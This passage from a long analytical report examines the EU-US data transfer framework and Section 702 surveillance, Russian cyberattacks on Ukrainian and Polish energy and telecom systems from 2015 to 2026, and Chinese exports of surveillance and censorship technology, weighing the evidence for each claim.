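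The right to complain is narrower, because it belongs only to people in "qualifying" countries, which the attorney general designates. A Brazilian cannot complain unless the attorney general adds Brazil to the list. A German who suspects unlawful surveillance complains to a German data protection authority, which forwards the complaint to Washington, where a civil liberties officer at ODNI investigates in secret. If the complainant is dissatisfied, the Data Protection Review Court, a panel of three judges from outside the government, examines the case and can order the agencies to delete data or take other steps. Unlike Amnesty in 2013, the complainant does not have to prove that he was surveilled. But he never sees the files, and he learns from the final letter only that the judges either found no violation or ordered a remedy, without learning which.

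The review court is part of the executive branch. The attorney general set it up by regulation and appoints its judges, and a president could abolish it. Although a foreign court forced the United States to offer redress, that redress still depends on American officials continuing to provide it.

The Commission accepted the new arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it before the General Court, the EU's lower court. Computer Weekly reported that the judges dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, finding that the framework ensured an adequate level of protection. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, the court held that bulk collection did not need advance approval as long as judges could review it afterwards, and that the Data Protection Review Court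 provided that review. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October, according to EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025).

The General Court judged American protections as they stood in July 2023, and they have weakened since. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one of five seats filled, too few to take most formal decisions. The Commission had counted on the board to review the new safeguards. The board, still short of members, did publish a review in September 2025, which ODNI cites as finding that the agencies had successfully updated their written procedures.

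On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. The agency enforces American companies' promises under the EU-US data transfer framework, and the EU requires such a supervisor to be independent. Schrems's organisation, noyb, asked the European Commission to withdraw its approval of the framework and announced that it would go to court, according to Mondaq's *Adekvansbeslutet för dataöverföringar mellan EU och USA utmanas*. The ruling may also cast doubt on the review court, whose judges are protected by limits on their dismissal.

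*The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) had already called the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington. The officials who run it disagree. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that an American and a European official each told a privacy conference in November 2026 that *Slaughter* did not threaten the framework's core functions. Both governments want data to keep flowing, so the officials' confidence is weak evidence of how the Court of Justice will rule.

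### The growth of Section 702

While these courts argued about safeguards, the NSA and FBI collected the communications of more foreigners. ODNI's published estimates of Section 702 targets start with 2013, and the number has risen every year except 2020, when the pandemic probably reduced it.

| Year | Estimated targets |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 89,138 |
| 2014 | 92,707 |
| 2015 | 94,368 |
| 2016 | 106,469 |
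| 2017 | 129,080 |
| 2018 | 164,770 |
| 2019 | 204,968 |
| 2020 | 202,723 |
| 2021 | 232,432 |
| 2022 | 246,073 |
| 2023 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 291,824 |
| 2025 | 349,823 |

The total nearly quadrupled in twelve years, and it grew by 42 per cent in the three years after Biden's order. It only approximates the number of people targeted, because a target can be a group, and the government counts each email address or phone number separately until it learns that several belong to the same target. It also leaves out people who only wrote to a target, and all collection outside Section 702. The growth shows that neither Obama's directive nor Biden's order reduced the programme's size, but it does not prove that the new targets were unjustified.

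In 2024 Congress also widened the purposes of surveillance by adding information about the international drug trade to the legal definition of foreign intelligence. The surveillance court rejected the government's first application to collect it in February 2025 and approved an amended one in April. According to ODNI, the judges wanted the NSA's and CIA's procedures to state explicitly the stricter standard for information about Americans. Foreigners also benefit somewhat from the court's supervision, because the government must report cases in which it targeted a foreigner without enough reason to expect intelligence.

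Some of the collection was clearly useful. The oversight board reported in July 2014 that Section 702 had helped the government understand terrorist networks and stop attacks. In about 30 of the cases it reviewed, the collection had first led investigators to an unknown plot or operative. About 40 cases involved only operatives and plots outside the United States, so the collection also protected foreigners. The board had access to classified files, which makes its report better evidence than officials' public claims, though the agencies had supplied the cases. The board also took a far more favourable view of Section 702 than of the phone records collection it had examined six months earlier.

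More recent claims of value are harder to assess. The *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) from the Democratic members of the House intelligence committee (HPSCI Minority) says Section 702 contributed to 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing. That shows heavy use, but the figure counts an article whether the contribution was a crucial warning or a minor detail, and it doesn't separate terrorism from diplomacy.

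### FBI searches and the fight over renewal

The FBI receives only part of what the NSA collects under Section 702, covering about 3 per cent of targets in 2025, and can search it for information about Americans. In an April 2022 opinion, the surveillance court recorded more than 278,000 improper searches. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a newsletter by Locke Step that favours a warrant rule, lists some of the people searched for: protesters arrested after the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Congress had created the authority for surveillance of foreigners abroad, but it had become a way to look into Americans' politics, as the NSA's watch list had been in the 1960s and 1970s.

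The FBI then tightened its procedures, and Congress wrote many of the changes into law in 2024. Searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Agents failed to log some searches, but the reduction is probably still large. The courts may restrict these searches further. In February 2025 a federal judge in New York became the first to hold that the government generally needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American. The case, which the Congressional Research Service analyses in *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, is now on appeal.

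The same demand has divided Congress. In 2024, a warrant amendment failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. In April 2026, about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats to defeat an 18-month renewal that Trump wanted, as Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026) recounts. Congress then passed a 10-day extension, followed by a 45-day one. Locke Step reports that in June the House voted 218 to 198 against a three-week extension. Many Democrats objected to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, and 19 Republicans objected to the lack of a warrant rule.

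The lapse on 12 June has changed little so far. Jay Clayton, now the director, testified in November that it had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden is holding out for major reforms.

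If Congress does nothing, foreigners could gain more protection than they have from any reform since 2013. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the government would generally need a separate court order for each target once the current authorisation expires in March 2027. It would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or an agent of one. The government could easily show this for a foreign ministry, but might not be able to for an engineer or journalist who corresponded with it. The gain could be short-lived, because two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. The NSA can also still intercept foreigners' messages outside the United States.

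### Whether spying on allies stopped

In January 2014, Obama promised that the United States would not monitor the leaders of its close friends and allies unless it had a compelling national security purpose. The United States refused to sign a binding "no-spy" agreement with Germany, so the promise rested on the president's word.

In June 2015, WikiLeaks published NSA reports from 2006 to 2012 on the French presidents Jacques Chirac, Nicolas Sarkozy and François Hollande. One described Hollande's concern about a Greek exit from the euro. A further release included a 2012 instruction to gather information on French companies' proposals for export deals worth more than $200 million. The instruction shows more interest in foreign contracts than American officials had acknowledged, but it does not show that anyone passed the results to American competitors. Because these documents predate Obama's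 promise, they cannot show that he broke it. The day after the first release, France's parliament gave final approval to a law expanding the country's own surveillance powers.

In December 2015, the *Wall Street Journal* published better evidence about what happened next. Current and former officials told Adam Entous and Danny Yadron that Obama had drawn up a list of protected leaders, including Hollande and Merkel, but had let the NSA keep monitoring some of their advisers. The list did not include Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The NSA intercepted Israeli officials' conversations as they campaigned against the nuclear agreement with Iran, and picked up some of their dealings with members of Congress. The sources were anonymous, but their account fits the careful wording of the promise. It suggests that the protection covered a few leaders but not their governments.

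In April 2023 journalists found that Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had been posting classified papers in an online chat group. One paper described South Korean officials' private discussions about whether to supply artillery shells that might end up in Ukraine, and attributed the information to signals intelligence. Others described conversations involving Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. South Korea's government called much of the material fabricated, and somebody had altered the casualty figures in at least one copy. But Teixeira pleaded guilty in 2024 to unlawfully keeping and sharing national defence information, which leaves little doubt that most of the papers were genuine. They show that the United States was still listening to a treaty ally and to the head of the UN almost ten years after Snowden's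 disclosures.

The war in Ukraine gave American officials a security reason to want that information. They had a weaker reason in the case of Greenland. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal*, again citing unnamed sources, reported that the administration had told intelligence agencies to learn more about the island's independence movement and local attitudes to American mining. Trump wanted to acquire Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally. Denmark's foreign minister summoned the senior American diplomat in Copenhagen to explain. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, condemned the leak but did not deny the order.

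## Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid and other civilian systems, 2015 to 2026

From 2015 onwards, hackers attacked services that ordinary people in Ukraine used, such as electricity, heating and mobile phones, whereas Stuxnet had damaged machines in a guarded nuclear plant. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014 and was backing armed separatists in eastern Ukraine. Western governments attribute most of the attacks to Sandworm, a hacking group they identify as Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia denies involvement.

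### The blackouts of 2015 and 2016

The first intruders entered the networks of Ukrainian electricity companies at least six months before they cut the power, according to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), a research centre at George Mason University. They sent employees emails with infected Office documents that installed BlackEnergy, a program criminals had long used. They then stole passwords and logged in to the control systems through the companies' remote-access connections.

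On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers struck three regional distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other, according to Claims Journal's *Ukraine Power Grid Hack Was Sophisticated* (2016), which draws on an American government investigation. The hackers took over the operators' workstations and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. At one company, staff watched the cursor move by itself. The hackers had logged them out and changed their passwords. About 225,000 customers lost power.

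The intruders also tried to slow the repair. They corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so staff could not close the breakers from the control room. They erased computers, and they flooded a call centre with calls to stop customers from reporting outages. Crews had to drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand, which took up to six hours. More than two months later, the companies were still operating with limited automatic control.

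Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation north of Kyiv lost power for a little over an hour, cutting off about a fifth of the city's supply at that time. A year earlier, attackers had opened breakers one by one themselves, but this time they used a program, which the Slovak security company ESET named Industroyer. It could send commands in four protocols, the standard formats in which grid equipment exchanges instructions, so its makers could adapt it to other grids. *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2017) cautiously describes it as the malware "reportedly used" in the attack.

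Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that Industroyer's makers had wanted to destroy equipment as well as cut the power. After opening the breakers, the program wiped the control computers. It then tried to disable the protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. Operators who could not see the state of the substation might then have restored the power by hand without this protection, and a surge could have wrecked equipment that takes months to replace. But the program sent its messages to the relays at network addresses written backwards, so they never arrived. Slowik's theory explains why the attackers would target the relays of a substation that had already lost power, but he inferred the plan from the code alone.

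### NotPetya

NotPetya began on 27 June 2017 with M.E.Doc, accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used to file taxes. The attackers had broken into its maker's update servers and used them to open a back door on customers' computers. From there NotPetya spread through each company's network, partly with EternalBlue, the tool stolen from the NSA. It also took passwords from the memory of infected machines, which let it reach computers that had Microsoft's patch against EternalBlue. It demanded $300 in bitcoin, but paying was useless, because the code victims had to send with their payment was random and nobody could have derived a decryption key from it.

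NotPetya hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and the radiation monitors at Chernobyl, then spread abroad through the internal networks of multinational companies. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, was also hit. The attackers may not have expected so much damage outside Ukraine, but they could have limited it. Their back door collected each company's registration number, so they could have chosen their victims. NotPetya also had nothing like the checks that stopped Stuxnet from sabotaging other plants.

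The usual estimate of the losses, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to *Wired* in 2018. The White House did not publish its method. Six large companies, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, reported losses totaling about $2.3 billion, though these figures are rough because they combine repair costs with estimates of lost sales. The rest of the $10 billion would have fallen on other companies, public bodies and Ukrainian businesses, many of which published no loss figures.

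Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days of the attack. Britain and the United States did so nearly eight months after it, on 15 February 2018. The *Washington Post* had reported in January that the CIA reached the same conclusion in November 2017, so doubt about who was responsible explains only part of the delay.

### Wartime attacks on Ukraine

About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, intruders disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. They had entered the network's management system through a misconfigured remote-access device and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, as did civilians in other countries. Thousands of French customers lost internet access, and the German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, though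 the turbines kept generating electricity. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia on 10 May, much sooner than they had after NotPetya.

In April 2022 Sandworm tried to use a new version of Industroyer against a regional electricity company. Ukrainian officials said that a blackout would have affected about two million people and that defenders had prevented it. *MIT Technology Review* obtained an earlier confidential document in which Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that nine substations had been temporarily switched off. Officials called that information preliminary and wrong. The attack did not cause a large blackout, but it may have had some effect.

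Sandworm succeeded on 10 October 2022, the day Russia began mass missile strikes on the grid. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported 13 months later, in November 2023, that the group had used a utility's own control software to open breakers. Mandiant did not name the utility or estimate how many people lost power. Because of the missile strikes, customers had little reason to suspect hackers.

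On 12 December 2023, a cyberattack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, cut off service to about 24 million customers, many of them for days, and air-raid alerts failed in some places. Illia Vitiuk, a senior official in Ukraine's security service, told *Reuters* that the hackers had been inside the company's systems since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. He was fairly sure that the hackers belonged to Sandworm.

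The next month, someone altered the readings of heating controllers in Lviv, and more than 600 apartment buildings went without heating for almost two days in freezing weather. According to Dragos, the attackers probably got in through a router that intruders had exploited in April 2023. Dragos did not attribute the attack to any government, so the evidence of Russian responsibility is weaker for Lviv than for the other cases.

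Sandworm also targeted Ukraine's food exports. In September 2025, it erased data at a grain logistics company, according to The Insider's *GRU-linked hackers wiped data at Ukrainian grain company after two-month intrusion*. ESET, which disclosed the case in October 2026, was highly confident that a separate group, UAC-0099, had broken in and handed its access to Sandworm. ESET could not confirm that the attack had disrupted grain operations, according to Reuters' *Russia-linked hackers used decentralised network in Ukraine cyberattack, ESET says*.

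### The attack on Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* traced the attack on the farms to internet-facing firewalls that required only a password. Many of the devices behind them still had default passwords. The intruders uploaded corrupted software that made some controllers restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. Grid companies lost contact with the farms, which kept producing electricity. At the heat plant, security software blocked a program that would have wiped the plant's computers.

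They did more damage at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reconstructs how they got in. The intruders went from a wind farm's firewall to a router connected to a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with its sites. Any device on that network could contact any other, and the intruders found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. After exploring the plant's systems for a week, they shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment equipment, and locked the operators out of the controllers.

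Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the intruders were still in the network, and no customer lost heat. The plant first blamed the shutdown on contractors who were doing maintenance, and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. The intruders had erased most of their traces, but one router kept its logs even after a factory reset, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. Without those logs, the most disruptive part of the operation might still be publicly attributed to a contractor's mistake.

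Official accounts sometimes exaggerated the danger. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* claimed that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska gave a similar figure, but for customers who received heat, and concluded that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

Experts disagree about which Russian group was responsible. ESET and Dragos blamed Sandworm with moderate confidence, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. CERT Polska found that the hacked servers and routers used in the attack largely matched those used by another group, known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which is linked to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. It thought the malware was not similar enough to Sandworm's earlier malware to support an attribution. The program used against the manufacturer did not help identify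 the group, because a language model had probably written most of it.

Both identifications could be partly right. CERT Polska could not rule out that Sandworm had taken part. ESET acknowledged that other groups might have carried out parts of the operation, according to Європейська правда's *У Польщі вважають, що хакери розвідки РФ причетні до кібератак на енергооб’єкти* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Reuters* report. Sandworm had used another group's access three months earlier, in the grain company case. Britain and the EU blamed Centre 16 in July 2026, but they did not explain the evidence in their statements. The statements therefore do little to settle the dispute between the technical experts, though both theories point to Russian intelligence.

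### Denials, charges and sanctions

The Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations. In June 2026 President Putin called European accusations of sabotage and cyberattacks baseless and said they were meant to justify Europe's own "aggressive plans", according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. In its denials, the Kremlin has offered no other explanation for the forensic evidence. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 over NotPetya, the grid attacks and other operations. No court has tested the charges, but The Insider says it has confirmed that several of the accused had links to the unit. Files leaked in 2023 from Vulkan, a Moscow contractor, also connect the unit with a tool for finding network weaknesses, though they do not tie it to a particular attack.

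The US government helped investigate the 2015 blackout but did not publicly accuse Russia at the time, and the next attack on the grid came within a year. The table lists the main responses since then and what followed them.

| Response | Later conduct attributed to Russia or pro-Russian hackers |
|---|---|
| Britain, the US and others blame Russia for NotPetya; US sanctions (February–March 2018) | Attack on thousands of Georgian websites (October 2019) |
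| EU sanctions on Unit 74455; US charges against six of its officers (July–October 2020) | Viasat and the attempted grid attack (February–April 2022) |
| US charges against three Centre 16 officers; joint statements on Viasat (March–May 2022) | Blackout (October 2022); Kyivstar (December 2023) |
| EU condemnation of GRU campaigns; British sanctions on GRU units (July 2025) | Grain company (September 2025); Poland (December 2025) |
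| EU and British sanctions over Russian cyber operations (July 2026) | Defacement of a Kyiv electricity company's website (December 2026) |

The years from 2018 to 2021 are the best evidence that pressure worked. No publicly known Russian attack in that time caused a blackout or spread around the world as NotPetya had. The sanctions may have contributed, but NotPetya had also hurt Russian companies, and Russia may have had less use for such attacks before the invasion. Some attacks may also have gone undiscovered. In the first days of the invasion, Brad Smith of Microsoft noted that the new attacks on Ukraine were precisely targeted and did not spread indiscriminately. That may have been a lasting change in method, though the targets were often still civilian.

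Charges and sanctions did not stop the units involved. Years before the Polish attack, American prosecutors had charged officers of both Unit 74455 and Centre 16, so whichever unit was responsible had continued despite the charges. The accused were in Russia, where American courts could not reach them. Russia was also under far heavier sanctions for the war, so sanctions for cyberattacks could add little pressure.

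The package of 13 July 2026 was the first that the EU and Britain had coordinated. EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) reports that the EU listed nine people and four organisations. Britain listed 24. EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, the accompanying EU statement, urged Russia to follow the UN's norms for state conduct in cyberspace. But OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* notes that the EU did not list Centre 16 itself.

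It is too early to judge the effect. On 2 December 2026, hackers replaced the home page of Kyiv's electricity distributor with propaganda, disrupting a site that residents used to cope with power cuts, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*. Ukraine's government blamed Russian hackers, but the evidence suggests that a pro-Russian activist group was responsible and does not show that the state directed it. More serious attacks could take months to come to light, as the one on the smaller Polish plant did.

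### How far the comparison holds

Most of these attacks took place during a war, and after February 2022 Russia was openly bombing the same power grid. Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity* reports that UN investigators found that strikes between December 2025 and May 2026 caused emergency power cuts for millions of people and left hundreds of thousands without heat for weeks. The blackouts caused by hackers were small and brief by comparison. A government willing to fire missiles at power stations was unlikely to spare them from hackers, so its wartime conduct is a poor guide to how a country at peace would use a secret advantage.

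The earlier blackouts and the Polish attack are more relevant. Russia had been fighting in Ukraine since 2014, but it denied being a party to that war and was not yet bombing power stations across the country. It was not at war with Poland either. Hackers could do damage that Russia could deny causing, while a missile strike would have been an open act of war.

Few of the tools Russia used were exclusive to it. BlackEnergy had circulated among criminals, EternalBlue came from the NSA, and the intruders in Poland relied heavily on passwords that nobody had changed. Sandworm erased the grain company's data with SDelete, a free Microsoft utility. Industroyer required rarer expertise, but the United States and several of its allies could have built something similar.

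Russia's victims lacked a way to respond in kind. In 2015 Ukraine had no known means of cutting off a Russian city's electricity through a computer network, and any retaliation risked a much larger Russian assault. That changed somewhat during the war, when Ukrainian hackers claimed destructive attacks on Russian internet providers and government systems. Poland could call on allies with powerful hacking forces, but the public response was limited to accusations, technical warnings and sanctions. Those allies had good reason to avoid trading attacks on civilian power supplies with a nuclear-armed state.

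## Chinese exports of surveillance systems

While Russia used its hackers against other countries directly, Chinese companies have sold many governments systems for watching their own citizens, building on technology China developed for its own police and censors. Critics say this trade strengthens autocrats, makes buyers dependent on China and gives Beijing hidden access to the buyers' networks. The evidence that it strengthens autocrats is much better than the evidence that it gives Beijing hidden access.

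### What the companies sell

The best-known product is the "safe city", a name used by Huawei, the largest supplier. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) describes a system in which cameras around a city send video to a command centre, where software combines it with criminal records and other government databases. The software can also recognise faces and number plates, so police can search for one person or car across the whole network.

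Other equipment inspects internet traffic using a technique called deep packet inspection. Ordinary network devices read little more than the address on each packet of data, but this technique also examines the contents. Even when a message is encrypted, the traffic can show which service someone is using, so the operator can block that service. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) reports that researchers have documented Huawei devices capable of deep packet inspection in 72 countries, at least 18 of which had used them for censorship.

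Chinese state banks often lend buyers the money for surveillance systems. In 2018 the Philippines agreed to build a 12,000-camera system with Huawei and another Chinese company. China's Export-Import Bank was to lend about 94 per cent of the nearly $400 million cost. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) thought cheap loans mattered most in countries such as Kenya, Laos and Uzbekistan, which might not otherwise have acquired the technology.

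Huawei usually supplies the core of a safe city system, and other firms, some of them Western, add cameras or software. The contract may include technical advice, and in some countries Huawei's engineers have stayed to help run the equipment. Buyers can limit Huawei's involvement. In Malta, the director of a safe city project said Huawei would have no direct access to the system, even for technical support. The Chinese government also provides training. It signed at least 205 police and security agreements with more than 74 countries between 2006 and June 2026, according to *China's Authoritarian Exports*, a news page from the Strauss Center at the University of Texas.

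### How many countries buy

Greitens's team searched company, government and media reports in four languages and found Chinese policing systems in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. They counted only full systems, not purchases of a few cameras. Three earlier Western studies had found between 18 and 52 countries, while Huawei claimed that its "safe city" systems alone were in more than 100 countries and regions. Greitens expected the true number to lie between the Western counts and Huawei's, because Huawei had a reason to exaggerate.

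Feldstein's index for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, found Chinese companies' AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American companies' in 32. Huawei alone supplied 50 countries, Japan's NEC 14 and IBM 11. One full-time researcher compiled the index with volunteers, mostly from sources published between 2017 and 2019. It records whether a country has such technology, not how much. IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* argued that the index greatly underestimated sales by Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker.

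China's lead looks smaller in a count of individual deals. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 surveillance AI deals between 2008 and 2021, of which Chinese firms made 250 and American firms 215. For smart-city systems, China had 158 deals and Germany 124. But this count gives the security equipment for one bridge the same weight as a system for a whole city.

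Israeli companies are strongest in spyware and in tools that extract data from phones. A 2023 Carnegie inventory found that 56 of the 74 governments known to have bought such products had dealt with firms based in or connected to Israel.

### Why governments buy

Democracies are customers too. Feldstein (2022) updated his index in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* and classed 52 of the 97 countries with AI surveillance as democracies. Beraja and colleagues found that strong democracies made about 18 deals on average, compared with 8.5 for other countries. But autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China, particularly in years of political unrest. American exports showed no such political pattern.

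Carter and Carter, however, found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei's technology, after allowing for factors such as population and income. The results probably differ because Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition, while most of the Huawei projects involved telecommunications, which any government might want.

Price and crime also affect adoption. Huawei's equipment can cost 30 per cent less than its competitors', and Carter and Carter found that poorer and more populous countries were more likely to receive it. Greitens found that adoption was more common where crime was high. Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years, though it might have risen further without them.

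Beijing's interests also affect who buys. Greitens (2025), in *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, told a US congressional commission that a country's strategic partnership with China was the strongest predictor of whether it had received Chinese surveillance technology. This could be because Beijing promotes sales to its partners, or because friendly governments trust Chinese suppliers more. She expects China to keep exporting such tools where this helps the Communist Party's security, but not to impose one model of government on the buyers. The International Republican Institute's *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* likewise found no apparent unified strategy to export repression. The Chinese state supports the trade with subsidised loans, but buyers also have their own reasons to want the technology.

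### The African Union headquarters

China paid for the African Union's $200 million headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that the building's computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. The transfers ran from January 2012 to January 2017, according to The China Project's *China denies report of bugging African Union building* (2018). *Le Monde* also reported that a later search had found microphones hidden in desks and walls, and that the African Union had replaced its servers.

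China and the African Union both rejected the story. China's ambassador to the African Union called it "absurd" (Elouazi, 2018, *China Denies Espionage on African Union headquarters in Addis Ababa*). Moussa Faki Mahamat, the head of the African Union's commission, said that the organisation had no secret files and nothing to spy on. He was speaking in Beijing, with China's foreign minister at his side (Africanews, 2018). The African Union had reason to avoid a quarrel with a country that had given it a headquarters, so its denial is weak evidence that the story was false.

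The accusation is not well proven either. *Le Monde* had several sources inside the African Union, but all were anonymous. Nobody has published the network records or a technical report, so outsiders cannot tell what the computers sent or who received it. A transfer at the same hour every night could have been an automatic backup, though that would not explain the microphones.

The Strategist's *The African Union headquarters hack and Australia's 5G network* (2018) pointed out that Huawei had signed a contract with the African Union on 4 January 2012 and was the main technology provider for its headquarters. That gave Huawei's staff an opportunity to spy on the building, but it does not show that they took part in any spying. In December 2020 *Reuters* reported that, according to an internal African Union memo, suspected Chinese hackers had been copying footage from the headquarters' security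 cameras. The memo is better evidence of spying than anonymous sources are, but it describes a break-in, not a weakness that a supplier had installed.

### Uganda and Zambia

In August 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had personally helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on their opponents. *Huawei technicians helped Uganda, Zambia govt spy on political opponents*, by Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin, described employees who worked inside the countries' cybersecurity forces. In Uganda, they helped officials get into a WhatsApp group belonging to Bobi Wine, a musician and opposition politician. Police then arrested him and dozens of his supporters. The spyware came from an Israeli company, according to The Herald's *Huawei technicians help governments in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*.

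In Zambia, the technicians reportedly helped the authorities find bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site. The evidence includes a Facebook post by the ruling party, published months before the newspaper's report, which said that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked down and arrested four bloggers (The China Project, *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents*, 2019). The party may have exaggerated to frighten other critics, but it had no obvious reason to invent Huawei's involvement.

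Huawei and both governments denied the report. A Ugandan spokesman called the accusations "totally false", according to OODA Loop. The *Journal* did not find that Huawei itself had known what its employees were doing, as SiliconANGLE's *Huawei employees allegedly helped African governments spy on opponents* (2019) points out. It also did not find that anyone had spied for Beijing, so the two cases concern help with the buyers' own repression.

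### The Geedge leak

Geedge Networks sells governments a version of the Great Firewall, the system that filters China's internet. Fang Binxing, who helped design the original, co-founded the company. In September 2025, news organisations and rights groups published findings from more than 100,000 leaked internal documents. They had studied the files for months, according to *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship technologies* (Baumann, 2025).

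The company's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, inspects the traffic on a country's internet connections. It can slow or block particular services, detect tools for evading censorship, and monitor individual mobile users in real time. The files include installation schedules and records of dealings with officials in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth, unnamed country. This account comes from InterSecLab, one of the groups that studied the leak, as summarised by Lantern, which makes a tool for evading censorship. Kazakhstan was the first foreign client, in 2018. The company also installed its equipment in Xinjiang and two other Chinese regions, according to slides from a meeting of the IETF, an internet standards body.

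Work in Myanmar began in 2023, two years after a military coup. Outside measurements are consistent with the files. OONI, a project that tests which sites and services people can reach, found that access to Psiphon, a popular tool for getting around censorship, was "highly limited" in Myanmar from June 2024 to March 2025.

Pakistan had bought its earlier monitoring system from Sandvine, a Canadian company, for $18.5 million. When Sandvine left in 2023, Geedge took over and reused some of Sandvine's hardware, as Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) explains. Sandvine's departure could have worked as an outside check, but it failed because Pakistan had another supplier.

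The documents are strong evidence of what Geedge sold and where, because their technical and commercial records agree with one another and with some independent measurements. They are weaker evidence of how each government used the equipment. Pakistan had 21 internet shutdowns in 2024, for example, but nobody has shown how many of them involved Geedge.

### Repression, dependence and covert access

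Carter and Carter provide the best test of whether exports increase repression. They studied 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received a large enough transfer, they used countries without one to estimate what would have happened without it. In autocracies, internet filtering, shutdowns and monitoring of social media rose by 20 to 25 per cent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10 per cent of that gap. Other Chinese aid had no similar effect, and neither did the general spread of internet access.

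In democracies they found no clear or consistent effect, probably because courts, journalists and campaigners can restrain the government. Costa Rica was among the largest recipients of Huawei technology. When its president set up a unit that collected confidential personal data, prosecutors raided his offices, and he closed the unit. Democracies with weaker institutions had less protection, including Zambia at the time its police arrested the bloggers.

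The study has weaknesses. It relies on experts' ratings of repression, since governments hide much of what they do. An autocrat planning a crackdown may also buy the equipment first, and no statistical method can fully separate the effect of the purchase from that of the plan. The study also did not compare Huawei with Western suppliers, so it cannot show that Chinese equipment does more harm than Sandvine's. It still supports the accounts from Uganda and the Geedge files, and together they make a good case that these exports help autocrats repress people.

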